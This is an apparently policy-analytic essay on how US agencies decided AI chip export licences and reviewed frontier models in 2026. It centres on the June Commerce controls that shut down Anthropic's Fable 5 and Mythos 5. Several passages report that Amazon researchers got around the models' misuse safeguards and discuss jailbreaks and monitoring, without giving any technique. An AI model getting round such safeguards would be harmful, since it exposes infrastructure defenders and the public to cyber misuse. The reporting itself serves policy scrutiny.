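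The chair does not have this power over every technology. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Operating Committee may decide by majority vote on jet engine hot sections, commercial communication satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". Congress added the last category in 2018. It could cover some AI technology, depending on what the government identifies as emerging or foundational. In 2021, Kim thought the government had made too little progress on identifying these technologies for anyone to predict how many cases would qualify.

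A licence's conditions can also change after the agencies have agreed on them. Reviewers often accept a sale on certain conditions, as Defense might if the Malaysian data centre promised to keep logs of what its tenant runs. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them (*Export Controls*, 2025). BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. It may have been right about many of them, but an agency that can't rely on a condition has more reason to oppose the licence. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other agencies before changing conditions.

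### How many cases reach each level

By Kim's figures, 1% of applications went to the Operating Committee, and 5% to 10% of the committee's decisions went on to ACEP. In a year with 40,000 applications, that would be roughly 400 cases at the Operating Committee and 20 to 40 at ACEP. Cases rarely went on to the Review Board.

These shares are historical, and the main text of BIS's latest annual report gives no newer ones. If they still held for the 30,500 applications of 2025, the Operating Committee would have had about 305 cases and ACEP between 15 and 30. ACEP's caseload would be small enough for assistant secretaries to read the papers on each case, and the Operating Committee's single chair could manage its caseload by deciding a little more than one case per working day. If agencies disputed 5% of applications instead, the chair would face about 1,500 cases a year, or six per working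 day.

There is some evidence that disputes over AI chips are more common than the old average. Eileen Albanese, a senior BIS official, said in January 2024 that more disagreements among the agencies were delaying semiconductor licences. She explained that the other agencies had needed time to digest BIS's complicated new chip rules (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says*, 2024). The Huawei restrictions had set off a similar rise in disputes.

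BIS has little spare staff for such a surge. GAO found that the part of the bureau that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while controls on China and Russia multiplied. The timetable works because the agencies agree about nearly everything. An AI body that used the same timetable, but whose agencies disagreed more often, would soon have a backlog.

### Lists of restricted and trusted buyers

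While the Operating Committee decides one transaction at a time, the End-User Review Committee decides how the government will treat a buyer in all its transactions. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It controls the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for items others might buy without one, and a similar list of military end users. It also approves "validated end users", trusted buyers who can receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment.

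The voting thresholds for the restricted lists appear in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the export regulations, and those for trusted buyers appear in its *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Add a party to the Entity List or the military end-user list | Majority |
| Remove a party from either list, or change its entry | Unanimity |
| Approve a trusted buyer, or add items it may receive | Unanimity |
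| Remove a trusted buyer, or items it may receive | Majority |

In both cases, it is easier to restrict a buyer than to trust one. If the Shanghai tenant were on the Entity List, Defense alone could block its removal at this level. It could also block an application for trusted status from the Malaysian data centre. BIS opened the trusted-buyer programme to data centres in 2024, but the supplement has no separate voting rule for them, so the general requirement of unanimity would apply.

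The bias toward restriction makes sense if wrongly trusting a buyer does more damage than wrongly restricting one. A trusted data centre could receive many shipments before anyone noticed a problem, while a wrongly listed company can ask the committee to reconsider. But the committee's unanimity rule may keep that company on the list long after most members think it should come off. The supplement requires regular reviews of the lists, which may help, but removal still takes a unanimous vote.

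A veto on this committee can be overridden, however, because a dissatisfied agency can appeal to ACEP, where a majority decides. Suppose Commerce, State and Energy want to remove a company from the Entity List and Defense refuses. Defense wins the first vote, but Commerce can appeal to ACEP and win there by three votes to one. Defense can then appeal to the Review Board and eventually to the President. The committee's unanimity rule still gives an objector more time and forces its opponents to involve political appointees.

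The committee normally has to vote within 30 days, and it can postpone a vote on the restricted lists only if every member agrees. If a committee reaches no majority decision on a listing by the deadline, the case moves to the next level. A tied vote at ACEP over whether to list a company would therefore go to the Review Board, whereas a tied vote over a licence leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place. The committee can also choose to notify a party individually through an is-informed letter, which its chair drafts.

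Changes to the lists affect the number of licence disputes. BIS added 142 parties to the Entity List in 2025 and in September revoked trusted-buyer authorisations in China, so more sales needed individual licences. How many of those become disputes depends largely on policy. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The report is openly partisan, and it compares a full presidential term with nine months without giving the number of applications. Even so, the different lengths of the periods can't fully explain the gap. The committees and their formal voting rules were much the same under both presidents, so the policy they applied, or the applications companies thought worth making, must have changed a great deal.

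### From chips to computing power

Two rules issued in 2026 have brought more decisions about compute access into this system. The first took effect on 15 January, after President Trump announced in December that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved customers in China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) explains that BIS had presumed it would deny licences for advanced AI chips going to China, but now judges applications case by case if the chips fall below two technical limits and the exporter ships them directly from the United States.

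One limit is that the chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing capability, must be less than 21,000. The other limits how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory. Applicants must also meet nine requirements, which include showing that American customers will not face delays, that the buyer screens its own remote users, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. The total performance of the chips exported under the licence cannot exceed half that of the identical chips sold for use in the United States.

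Meeting these requirements gets the applicant a case-by-case review, not a licence. This review makes the Operating Committee's work harder because the chair has to decide how much confidence to place in the certifications. Under a presumption of denial, the chair starts from refusal, and whoever wants the sale has to justify an exception. Commerce can assess the claims about domestic supply, but Defense and the intelligence agencies may know more about whether a remote user has military ties. The number of such cases may stay small because, according to Flanagan and colleagues, the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would not approve H200 imports outside exceptions such as research institutions.

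The second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers renting computing power. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely did not fall under the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia still needed a licence. But if a Malaysian company owned the data centre, a Chinese customer could rent the same chips there without one.

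BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. Fewer than 600 chips just below the January limit would exceed it, so the 2,000 chips for Malaysia probably would as well. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

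BIS reviews these applications case by case too. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the requirement for these countries if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

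Licensing normally ends with a decision about a shipment, but the November rule continues to apply to the chips after they arrive. If a Malaysian data centre owner installs them for local customers and signs a Shanghai tenant a year later, the owner will need a licence then. The applicant may be a foreign company that has never dealt with BIS, and the agencies will be deciding whether an existing data centre may take on a customer. This is more like the continuing supervision of a CFIUS agreement than licensing the sale of a machine tool.

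Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The dispute process can itself take 90 days, not counting pauses, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for the President's decision at the deadline. If its application took the 2025 average of 62 days, it would have to apply by about 17 December to get a decision in time. The Operating Committee may therefore receive a cluster of urgent cases under a rule that nobody has yet interpreted.

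The officials who will decide these cases apparently did not write the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which has a vote at any of the three levels of licence disputes. The commerce secretary can add countries to the licensing requirement after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Defense and Energy will vote on the resulting disputed applications, but the rule does not require anyone to consult them about which countries to add.

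## How the US government handled frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government had nothing for frontier models comparable to its export-licensing committees, which have had three decades to settle who votes and how long each step takes. In June, without an interagency review, the Commerce Department used an export control to restrict two of Anthropic's models. President Trump had signed an order on reviewing such models ten days earlier, but the agencies had not yet built the process.

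### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's 2 June order gives three departments 60 days to design the process: the Treasury, Defense (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the director of CISA). They must consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and Commerce (through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). Other agencies can take part "as appropriate".

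The departments have to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director then decides which models are covered.

| Office | Designing the process | Designating a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Shares the lead | No stated role |
| NSA, for Defense | Shares the lead | Decides |
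| CISA, for Homeland Security | Shares the lead | Advises |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises |
| Science adviser | Advises | Advises |
| NIST, for Commerce | Advises | No stated role |
| State and Energy | Not named | Not named |

The director of the NSA has to ask for advice but doesn't have to follow it. The list of advisers also has some odd gaps. CAISI, the government's civilian testing unit within NIST, has no guaranteed say in which AI models count as covered. State and Energy vote on export licences for AI chips, but section 3 of the order, which sets up the process, mentions neither department.

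The order is somewhat unclear about how much the director decides. It requires the departments to "determine the threshold" for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Most readers have taken this to mean the decision about a particular model, but it could also mean the decision about where the threshold lies, in which case the NSA would both set the standard and apply it.

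The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA. Presumably its staff already have the clearances and hacking expertise that a classified cyber test requires, and a single decision-maker can give a developer a quick answer. These are good reasons for the NSA to run the test, but weaker ones for its director to decide alone what the results mean, because the agency also has its own uses for such models.

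Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the wait for a public release could be much longer than 30 days.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, this clause was an addition. It limits only what that section authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers Congress has given each department, including Commerce's power over exports. The Center for American Progress called the June export controls a stark contradiction of the clause. The controls went against its spirit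 but did not breach its wording.

The order has no voting rule for the three departments that share the lead, and it gives developers and agencies no way to appeal a designation they disagree with. It also sets no default outcome if the government finds a danger on day 29 or has not finished testing by day 30. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could in theory release the model anyway. By contrast, a deadlock in CFIUS goes to the President with a written account of who disagreed and why.

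Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money. Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order required it to set up. The agencies therefore had to design a review on existing budgets while hurrying to adopt the models they would be reviewing.

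### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to prevent misuse such as hacking, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

The company had also let outsiders attack the safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing them. None found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually. It also thought no developer could prevent narrower bypasses,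 so it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) compiles reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the government acted on a warning from a company with its own stake in the matter. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason.

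On Friday several senior officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow problem, not a general failure of the safeguards. Bessent reportedly told Amodei that this was a bad decision.

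At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from Commerce. It was an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS normally uses these letters when it is worried about a particular product or buyer and does not want to wait for a published rule. This one required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

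Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's call. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick issued a letter with the first exemptions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. They covered certain trusted partners, those partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, but the public still had neither model.

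Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including detecting and addressing security problems proactively. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

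### Where the two accounts conflict

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. Officials told Axios that the talks had begun early that day.

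A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not describe the threat. According to a source familiar with the company, nobody had mentioned a national security threat before then. The letter arrived more than four hours after that call, which is consistent with officials having spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic, but the two sides' accounts of the morning conflict. Neither side seems to dispute that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down before sending the letter, or that Anthropic kept them running.

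There is more disagreement about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to it. Nearly 80 security experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws.

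An administration official, however, told Axios that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. The official was describing what someone might get out of the model with a better bypass, which does not really answer Anthropic's point about what Amazon's researchers had actually got out of it. If a small gap in the safeguards suggests that a large one is near, officials could reasonably worry even though the flaws in the demonstration were trivial. Anthropic itself had said that a universal jailbreak would probably turn up one day.

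Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That suspicion would explain the hurry, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the controls. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the controls were an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security caution. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little to judge by.

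### The legal grounds and Kessler's testimony

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the letter, according to Mayer Brown. The first, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

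Mayer Brown regarded several parts of this as new. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered AI model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology or its use over the internet as an export. BIS's earlier opinions had suggested that remote access was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS did not already have it.

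The lawyers did find some basis for the second ground, because BIS could cite the models' reported hacking abilities as public evidence that foreign military intelligence services might want them. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that. A customer with employees in Canada has already sued.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the letter's controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

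Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Amazon's warning had prompted the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. His answers leave unclear when CAISI evaluated the bypass, or whether it could have done so in the 24 hours before the letter.

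Kessler may well be right that no agency has to approve an is-informed letter, but the statute behind the letter requires an interagency process at an earlier stage. Section 4817(a) directs the President to set up a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other relevant agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies. The agencies must use public and classified information, including what they have learned from CFIUS cases. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

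Subsection (b)(1) then requires Commerce to control the technologies that this process has identified. It explicitly permits interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. This supports the government's position, because Congress clearly expected some letters to individual companies. But the letters are meant for technologies that the agencies have already identified together, and nothing public shows that they had identified Fable 5, or models like it, this way.

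The first ground could support a worldwide control, but only after an interagency process that apparently did not take place. The second ground needs no such process, but it covers only military intelligence in a few countries. Citing both in one letter does not obviously create a power to control every foreigner's access without an interagency process.

At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

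### Would a committee have done better?

Speed is the best argument for what Commerce did. A disputed export licence can take 53 days to get through the Operating Committee, and the End-User Review Committee normally has 30 days to vote. Commerce acted about a day after Amazon's call. If foreign intelligence services really had been about to use the bypass, a decision a month later would have come too late. A committee review would also have revealed the details of the bypass to more people, some of whom might have had little to add on a technical question.

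Those deadlines are for routine work, though, and an emergency committee could meet by telephone. In effect, one did on 12 June, when the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce joined the calls, so the government had already taken the time to consult. But it had no agreed list of who should be on the calls, and no rule required anyone to put objections in writing or to test Amazon's finding first.

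Such a test might have settled part of the dispute. Anthropic said that other models could find the same flaws, and CAISI or the NSA could have checked this by giving those models the same software. If Anthropic was right, officials would no longer have had to argue about whether Amazon's finding was special, though they would still have had to decide how much to worry about a more powerful bypass.

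The government also had narrower options. It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the organisations defending critical infrastructure on the first day instead of two weeks later. Anthropic said it shut the models down worldwide because of the short notice, so the government could have given it a few days to work out how to tell foreign users from American ones. Or the government could have asked for better monitoring while the models stayed online, which resembles at least one of the conditions it eventually accepted. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical limits in a temporary category of the export rules, so that every developer would know which capabilities worried the government.

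Different agencies would have had reasons to raise these options. CISA is supposed to help hospitals and utilities get advanced models to defend themselves, and the letter cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5. State would have had to deal with the reaction abroad just before the G7 summit in France. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. Allied governments may have less reason to buy American AI after seeing the United States turn it off overnight, and someone in the discussion should have been responsible for pointing this out.

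Sacks would reply that officials offered a narrower remedy when they asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and that the company refused. Even on this account, it is unclear what would have counted as a fix. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked the technique Amazon used, but it did not believe anyone could make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. A committee would have had to say how much remaining risk was acceptable. It might also have ordered the same shutdown on the same evidence, since agencies are seldom blamed for being too careful about hacking.

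The argument about speed also applies only to the first day or so. The controls stayed in place for another two and a half weeks, long enough for a committee to run tests, hear from Anthropic and consider exemptions. The fairest criticism of the June decision is probably that it was an emergency measure with no expiry date or scheduled review, so how long it lasted depended on private negotiations. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, both accept that the government should have some power to restrict models, and object mainly to how it used that power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress has proposed that Congress could let the President restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

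### The framework and what followed

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience before any framework existed. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked for a limited preview, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI complied voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the order. The order's text allows a developer to release a model if the government does nothing, but OpenAI waited for the government to agree.

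The departments finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but the White House declined to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The order classifies the cyber test and its threshold, which makes sense because a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. The reason for keeping the procedure secret too is less clear.

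Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed at a meeting with companies on 4 August. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the framework may cover more kinds of danger. It may also cover fewer models. For example, an older closed model could pass the NSA's threshold for hacking and still not count as state of the art.

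From a safety point of view, the framework's strangest choice is to exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are impossible to withdraw, yet the framework instead reviews the models that are easiest to withdraw. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the exemption.

There are practical reasons to exempt open models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That does not explain why American developers of open models should be exempt. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have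 released them. This does not fully settle what the government might ask for before release.

The people briefed on the framework also said that during the 30 days, the government would hold the models in secure environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so that the tests would apply to something close to the final product. Even then, a bypass may appear only after the public starts using a model. One appeared within two days of Fable 5's release, although the government had taken part in testing the safeguards. The reported details do not cover what the agencies would do if this happened again.

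Various administration officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. Consulting several agencies could correct the order's reliance on the NSA, but no known rule determines who prevails if the NSA wants to delay a model and Commerce wants it released. Influence may also depend on access to the President. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the Vice President's office has no formal task under the order but generally takes part in AI policy, and Sacks remains an influential voice from outside the agencies.

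The secrecy affects some companies more than others. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details of the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller developers and makers of open models had mostly been left out of the briefings, which the organisations argued favoured the largest companies. A small developer that expects to build a covered model in 2027 can't prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the terms. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

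In the autumn the administration turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump was also planning a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

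In early December, the companies agreed to a set of deadlines, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They may improve safety inside the companies, but they don't help agencies decide whether to allow a release.

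The body that negotiated these dates, the Super Intelligence Force, is the closest thing the government now has to an interagency committee on AI. Trump announced it on 4 October, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told the force to coordinate the government's work on AI but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. It may become a forum for discussion, or it may decide which models companies can release. Clayton has a larger role in the force than in CFIUS, where his office analyses the threat and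 has no vote.

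## Choosing the members, the lead agency and the chair

A committee is only one way to decide whether a developer may release a powerful model. In April 2024, four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, suggested that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence before release. The licensing body would look only at safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Their framework (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) listed four options for that body: a new interagency body, possibly modelled on CFIUS; the Department of Commerce; the Department of Energy; or a new agency.

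By December the senators had chosen Commerce. They and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), that would have put the office inside the department. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

### A committee and its alternatives

A single department can act quickly and hire its own experts, and everyone knows whom to blame if it gets a decision wrong. Commerce already has BIS's export powers and CAISI's testers. Energy has the national laboratories, powerful computers and decades of experience with nuclear secrets. But other departments' knowledge may count only if the lead department asks for it. In June 2026 Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without an interagency review.

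An independent commission suits technical rulings that have to stay consistent for decades. Traditionally the President could not dismiss its members over policy, so they could refuse a powerful company or the White House without risking their jobs. That protection has weakened. President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and his administration has extended White House review of new rules to independent agencies, according to Just Security's *The Missing Convener*. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration has also debated an AI body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. David Sacks opposes any new AI regulator.

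In Britain, a single Cabinet Office minister decides whether to clear an investment, impose conditions on it or block it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A unit of civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, first collects the views of other departments and the intelligence agencies. No department can hold up a deal by refusing to agree, and Parliament and the courts know who made the decision. The unit began in the business department and moved to the Cabinet Office in 2023, which took the decision away from the ministry closest to industry. But outsiders can't easily tell whether another department objected, and a minister who resists the prime minister can lose the job.

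The case for a committee is that no single agency has all the relevant knowledge or all the responsibility. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe areas where Congress has given several agencies the same function, or different parts of a larger one. They doubt that merging the agencies would help much. Congress seldom agrees to a merger, the President can't carry out a large one alone, and the old conflicts may continue inside the new organisation. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined scores of agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, yet disputes over who handled drug trafficking persisted. The staff of a new AI agency would still disagree about trade and security, but they would do so in private.

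Separate agencies can also compete, contribute different expertise and provide some backup if one fails. But they spend time coordinating, and nothing may happen if each has to consent. Freeman and Rossi find that coordination gets harder as the number of agencies and missions grows. In a reply to their article, Biber (2012) writes that we will always have to choose between lumping decisions together and splitting them up.

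For frontier models, the committee seems most useful in contested cases. One office could run the tests and clear the uncontroversial models, much as BIS handles most export licences without a formal dispute.

### How agencies treat goals outside their main mission

Congress often gives a single agency conflicting goals. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) uses research on employers and employees to predict that when work on one goal makes another harder to reach, the agency will do too much work on the goal that is easier to measure and neglect the other. This can happen even if the officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress rewards the results it can see.

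The Forest Service had to produce timber and protect wild land. As timber became more valuable, there was evidence that the service was reopening areas it had once closed to loggers. In 1964 Congress reserved to itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Congress can't take back decisions like this often, since the point of an agency is to save it the work of making them.

Officials can count AI export sales, licences issued and days of delay, but not the attacks on hospitals that a cautious decision prevented. A trade department that sincerely cares about both sales and preventing attacks will therefore still tend to favour sales. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) offers some statistical support for this. Federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same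 people or companies at once. Commerce would have to do both with AI developers. But separating the missions can also lead to neglected goals or poor coordination, according to the study.

Another remedy is to let a second agency speak for the neglected goal, an arrangement J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman describe as agencies acting as lobbyists. Biber recounts their study of hydroelectric dam licensing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was supposed to consider the environment but had prioritized quick approvals. In 1986 Congress told it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. The commission then attached more environmental conditions to licences, and the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.

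Their evidence is a correlation, and their analysis left out the possible effect of lawsuits. Biber also doubts that comments would work as well when the stakes are higher, because the deciding agency can ignore them. Agencies are also often reluctant to criticise one another openly. The stronger version gives the second agency legal power. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service can stop other agencies' projects from wiping out an endangered species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. This protects the neglected goal better but leads to more litigation.

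A designer can therefore give an agency influence without giving it a veto. Freeman and Rossi list several grades of influence, which range from optional consultation to a requirement that the other agency concur. Two intermediate grades are a duty to respond publicly and, stronger than that, a default position, under which the deciding agency follows the adviser's recommendation unless it can justify departing from it. Under Executive Order 14409, CISA advises the NSA on which models count as covered, but the order doesn't require the NSA to answer CISA's objections. Requiring the NSA to answer in writing would be a modest change, while a default position would give CISA much more weight.

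An agency has a good claim to a seat if it offers expertise the others lack, or if its main mission is a goal the others would neglect. CISA qualifies because it protects civilian networks, and the Department of Energy because of its work on nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are one of the senators' four risks, but none of the offices named in the order's review process has public health as its main mission. The Department of Health and Human Services would be the obvious addition, though it could join only for models with dangerous biological capabilities, as the Department of Agriculture joins CFIUS for deals involving farmland.

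### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic warning about a lead agency with two missions. A 1954 law required it both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, it was supposed to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

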